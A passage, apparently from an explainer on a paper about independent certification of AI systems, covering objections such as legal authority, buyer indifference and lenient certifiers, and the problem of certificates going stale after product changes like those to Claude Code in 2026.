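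Another objection to certification is that safety rules should come from law, which has democratic authority and can punish violators. One reply is that law should set the minimum, but certification can adapt faster and reward companies that do more. In June 2026, Connecticut combined the two by creating a pilot programme in which independent organisations check AI systems against goals set by the state.

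Buyers may also ignore certificates and choose on price. One remedy may be for large customers to require certification. Many suppliers adopted SOC 2, a voluntary auditing standard for how firms protect customer data, after large customers began to require it. A certifier that depends on its clients' fees may also become lenient, so the paper calls for public oversight and regular checks that different certifiers reach similar verdicts.

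They say less about how quickly a certificate could go out of date. Between 4 March and 16 April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that made Claude Code worse. A certificate issued on 1 March would have described a configuration that most users no longer had by 4 March. Certifiers would need to state which changes invalidate a certificate, and suppliers would need to tell them when they make such a change.
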